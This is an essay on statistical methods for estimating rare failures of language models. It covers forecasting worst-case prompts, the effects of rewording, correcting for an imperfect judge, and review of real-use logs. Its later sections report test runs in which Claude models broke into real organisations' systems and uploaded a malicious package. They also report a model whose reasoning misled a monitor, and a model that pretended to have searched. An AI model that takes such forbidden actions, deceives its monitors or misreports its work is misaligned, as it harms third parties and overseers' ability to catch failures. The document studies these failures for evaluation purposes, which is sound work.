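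The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test makes the bad answer the more likely one, and in those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points. When the researchers averaged the probabilities over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

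A forecast can also help a red team decide which model to spend its budget on. A stronger model writes better attacks, but a cheaper one can write many more for the same money. Jones and colleagues forecast which of two Claude models would find the more effective prompt in 223 such comparisons. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

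### When the line points in the wrong direction

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the most detailed criticism of the method. They show that its errors have several causes, which can push the forecast in opposite directions.

Chance tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but such a score is closer to a one-in-1,800 event when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The line therefore rises too quickly. This may partly explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum describe other ways of assigning the ranks that remove this bias, but not the random error.

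A bend in the tail can make the forecast wrong. The forecast is too high if the scores level off near a maximum, because the line continues past it, and too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line.

The forecast can also be too low because the test missed a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would include none of these attacks 87% of the time, while 891 prompts in real use would include at least one 94% of the time. When the test misses the attacks, its ten worst prompts provide no information about the attacks that set the maximum in real use.

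Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low at some scales. At each model's least favourable scale, the true worst probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

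Those tests were much smaller than the ones Jones and colleagues used. When Schwarzer and Niekum extended 5,000 prompts to 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five risk scores, including one based on offensive first words. An evaluator therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt ruined the models, which then answered mostly with asterisks. A gentler version preserved normal answers and reduced the error by a factor of about three. But a model can learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. They checked longer answers and found no leaks, and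 they recommend such checks to anyone who uses the method.

### What rewording does to a forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A benchmark breaks this assumption if it contains only one carefully written version of each request, because users will phrase it in many different ways.

Angell and colleagues, whose rewording of a question about xenophobic attitudes had such a large effect on Phi-4, found the same pattern in two other models:

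| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.9 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 in a million | 45% |

A typical rewording has less effect, but a forecast of the worst prompt depends most on the worst rewording. A benchmark with only the original wordings could produce ten low scores and a reassuring forecast line, while users accidentally write prompts that are much more likely to cause failures.

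Angell and colleagues then made their own forecast from all 7,725 rewordings, 25 for each of 309 requests. They put a random 30% in a test set and used it to predict the other 70%. If *F* is the share of test prompts with a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is

1 − *Fⁿ*

For example, if 2 of 2,000 test prompts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The predictions matched the results on held-out prompts well.

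This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because it doesn't involve extending a line beyond the worst test prompt. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. By the rule of three, after 2,000 such test prompts, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 exceeds the threshold could still be as high as 78%.

The random split also put different rewordings of almost every request in both sets, so the result shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests. Holding back all 25 versions of some requests would test whether it also works for new requests.

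### Drawing test prompts from real conversations

An evaluator can reduce the mismatch by taking test prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier version of ChatGPT, had a new model write the next answer, and counted the failures. After release, they compared the predicted failure rates with the actual ones.

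Across 20 types of misbehaviour and three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Among the 11 types whose rates changed by at least half, the predictions were more accurate than that assumption for 8.

The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error from using older prompts would have been a factor of about 2.5. So prompts from one version can be a good guide to the next version's behaviour, at least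 when people use both in similar ways.

Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts with that much error are still accurate enough for a rough check.

The method counts failures directly, so it would probably miss the rarest ones, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Old conversations also can't show how people will use features added later. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to a new model's weaknesses.

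### No line covers a stratum without prompts

The simulation at OpenAI left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. Adding more ordinary chats, however many, would have given the researchers no direct evidence about these uses.

Likewise, if the test has no prompts from one stratum, a fitted line describes only the others. The method cannot detect this, because the ten worst prompts may form a perfect line even without the missing stratum.

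Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's prompts are in a rare language, and one in ten of those fails half the time. Among 100,000 prompts, about ten would fail that often. An evaluator who tests only English might get the 1.7% forecast from the example.

If the evaluator sampled the rare language separately, 29 prompts would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the bad ones. Sampling from all traffic would take about 30,000 prompts to reach the same chance.

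An untested stratum that makes up 0.1% of prompts adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the behaviour frequency. But once users are likely to send even one prompt from that stratum, the upper bounds on worst-prompt risk and aggregate risk both become 100%, because that prompt might always fail. An evaluator who publishes a forecast of either risk should therefore list the strata that supplied the test prompts and limit the forecast to them.

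## Counting rare failures when the judge makes mistakes

Estimates and forecasts of rare failures depend on a judge, meaning the person, classifier or model that decides which outputs count as failures. A few mistakes by the judge hardly change the result when failures are common, but the mistakes can outnumber the real failures when those are rare.

Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, of which 10 are failures. The judge flags 90% of the failures (its *true positive rate*) and 0.1% of the harmless outputs (its *false positive rate*).

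| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless outputs | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are real failures. An evaluator who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the true rate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model as the judge to estimate every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Missing 10% of violations makes the estimate only 10% too low, but when the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the estimate. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false flags. A safety evaluator may prefer to tune the judge mainly to avoid misses, because missing a catastrophe is far worse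 than spending time reading false flags.

### Correcting for known error rates

The judge flags some of the failures and some of the harmless outputs, so

observed rate = (true positive rate × failure rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − failure rate))

Solving for the failure rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it as

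failure rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.1009% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. But the evaluator has to know the false positive rate almost exactly. This table shows what happens if the estimate of that rate is slightly off:

| False positive rate used (true value 0.10%) | Result if the true failure rate is 10% | Result if it is 10 in a million |
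|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 10.01% | 121 in a million |
| 0.10% | 10.00% | 10 in a million |
| 0.11% | 9.99% | −101 in a million |

For the common failure the error hardly matters. For the rare one, it makes the result 12 times too high or negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Let θ be the failure rate, *p* the observed rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. If the judge has assessed *n* outputs, and people have labelled *m*₀ harmless outputs and *m*₁ failures to measure the judge's errors, the variance of the corrected rate is about

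[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)²

With 10,000 labelled harmless outputs and 100 labelled failures, the middle term is about 100 times the first and a million times the last. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the false positive rate. The estimate is 10 in a million, with a 95% margin of about 690 in a million.

Reducing that margin to 5 in a million would require people to label about 190 million harmless outputs, however many outputs the judge assessed. They could get the same precision without the judge by labelling 1.5 million outputs chosen at random. A weak judge is a problem at any failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the interval can widen sharply when the judge barely distinguishes failures from harmless outputs, because *t* − *f* in the formula is then close to zero.

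Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the observed rate. In the chatbot example, the false positive rate is 99% of the observed rate, so the correction is badly needed but too imprecise to use.

### Passing a model with an imperfect judge

An evaluator may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge.

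Suppose the limit is 1%, the true positive rate is 90%, and the false positive rate estimated from human labels is 2%. The judge would then flag 2.88% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit. The test subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in all three rates. With 100,000 judged outputs, 100 labelled failures and 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, a model passes only if the judge flags less than 2.15% of its outputs, which requires a true failure rate of about 0.17% or lower.

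With only 100 labelled harmless outputs, the cutoff drops to 0.6%. The judge flags about 2% of even a perfect model's outputs, so any model would be unlikely to pass, and the result would be unresolved. Feng and colleagues show that a test using only the human labels sometimes has more power than one that also uses the judge.

### How often model judges are wrong

Several recent studies compared model judges with human labels on safety tasks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested the benchmark's own judge. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) and *SARSteer* (2025) checked the judges used for their results.

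| Study | Human-labelled outputs | Failures the judge missed | Harmless outputs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 859 | 16.4% | 37.9% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 13% | about 13% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 1.6% | 13.7% |

Two of these papers report error rates that are too low because they divide by the wrong total. In *SARSteer*, the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe outputs, but the paper calculates the false negative rate out of all 500 outputs. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7%, or 10 of all 270 outputs. Its other figures imply that only about 75 outputs were harmless, so the rate should be about 13%. Using the published rates in the correction would give the wrong answer.

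Even correctly calculated error rates may not carry over to another set of outputs. The judge for the MLCommons benchmark flagged 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts. With the error rates in the table, the correction gives

(18.65% − 37.9%) / (83.6% − 37.9%) = −42%

A negative failure rate is impossible, so the judge must have falsely flagged responses less often on the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled set contained more ambiguous responses. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise and rely on comparisons between models instead. But they acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ from model to model, which would bias the comparisons too.

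In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%). The researchers then gave a balanced selection of these outputs to four other judges, whose accuracy was close to chance and varied with the model, the attack and the type of harm. These were unusually hard cases because every output had already triggered one judge, and the judges would do much better on plain refusals. The mistakes still changed the ranking of attacks in one comparison, where an attack that makes many attempts went from most successful to least successful after the researchers corrected for false flags.

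Nobody labelled the outputs that the first judge had passed, so the study can't show how many failures it missed.

### A judge that flags nothing

The correction doesn't work when the reported rate is zero, because the rate would be zero whether the agent made no mistakes or the check missed them all. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them, such as the agent treating items as if they were in the basket when they were not.

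The cause was a design flaw. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge noted possible bugs in 125. But the pass/fail check didn't use those notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. This is one small study by one company, but any evaluator can look for the same flaw by running known failures through the whole system.

### Checking the flags, then checking the rest

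*Two-stage review* works better for rare failures. The judge flags outputs, and people read every one it flags. In the chatbot example, they would read about 1,009 outputs and find the 9 real failures among them. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's false positive rate, because people remove the false flags.

The reviewers have to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 false flags, they would add 10 false failures to the 9 real ones. A second person should therefore read every confirmed case, which takes little time because there are so few.

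People also need to check some of the outputs that the judge did not flag, or they will never learn what it missed. If they check a random sample and find nothing, the rule of three limits how many failures could remain among the million outputs:

| Unflagged outputs checked, all harmless | Missed failures still possible |
|---|---|
| 300 | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 100 |
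| 260,000 | about 10 |

After 3,000 checks, the evaluator has found 9 failures and can conclude only that there are no more than about 1,000 in total. The evaluator would need 260,000 checks to show that the judge caught roughly half of the failures.

Pinterest samples risky content more often to make its checks more productive. It gives every item at least a small chance of selection, then reweights the results. This improves the estimate if the risk scores are good, but it can weaken the upper bound. Suppose an evaluator can make 20,000 checks and uses half of them on the 10,000 unflagged outputs with the most suspicious scores. If none of the checks finds a failure, about 300 failures could remain among the other outputs. With a simple random sample of 20,000, that number would have been about 150.

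Evaluators can also mix known failures into the outputs and count how many the judge catches. If it catches 300 out of 300, it probably misses at most 1% of failures like those. But evaluators can only plant kinds of failure that somebody has already recognised, so this doesn't show how well the judge catches new kinds.

### What ChatGPT's users revealed

Records of real use reach people and situations that no test included. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, which gives these absolute numbers:

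| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also count people in distress, not bad answers from ChatGPT.

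Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations. The updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 92% of these, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI calls the user figures initial estimates that "may change materially", and says its detection system has to accept some false flags to catch enough real cases. The announcement doesn't give the system's error rates. If the system caught 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the true number would be about 180,000 instead of the estimated 560,000. If it made no false flags but caught only half of the real cases, the true number would be 1.1 million.

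Using expert reviewers would still leave some uncertainty. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Break-ins during tests

Reviewing records can also uncover failures in situations no one planned to test. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find hidden text on another computer. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

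In its September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. It had been missed by the first search, which had excluded a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

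Finding all four again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. Randomly checking some of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would help, but even if 30,000 checks found no incidents, the first stage could still have missed up to about 47,000.

The second stage could miss cases too, because a model's reasoning can mislead an AI judge. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. When one of Anthropic's monitors later reviewed the record, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about half after Anthropic removed the model's reasoning.

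Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no intended solution within its limits. The configuration error created that situation. Anthropic later rebuilt a version of it and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. A fixed test would probably have produced lower rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs. But the results suggest that the failure was rare overall only because the situation was rare. At a rate of 82%, three runs in that situation would have had a 99% chance of showing the failure at least once.

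### What the records leave out

The main drawback of learning from real use is that people learn of a failure only after it has done harm. Fifteen systems installed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic discovered the January break-in seven months after it happened.

Complaints are an especially poor way to count failures. Dobi and colleagues note that people often don't report harmful content, particularly if they were looking for it. They also note that Pinterest's estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. A random sample of the logs can include people who never complain, though not people who have left.

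Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot once a week. It fails 60% of the time for the 500 who write in a certain dialect, and never for the others. If each person stops using it the first time it fails them, the overall failure rate falls from 30% in the first week to 17% in the second and 8% in the third. The chatbot appears to improve only because the people it serves badly are leaving.

A company with billions of conversations can collect extra ones in a rare language, but it can't enlarge its sample of a group it can't identify, such as users of a particular race.

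The judge may also be less accurate for a small group. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time in both English and a rare language, and the judge catches 90% of failures in each. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in English and 3% in the rare language, the observed failure rates are 1.9% and 3.9%, so the chatbot seems to fail about twice as often in the rare language. To correct this, the evaluator needs human labels for answers in that language, and speakers who can provide them may be hard to find.
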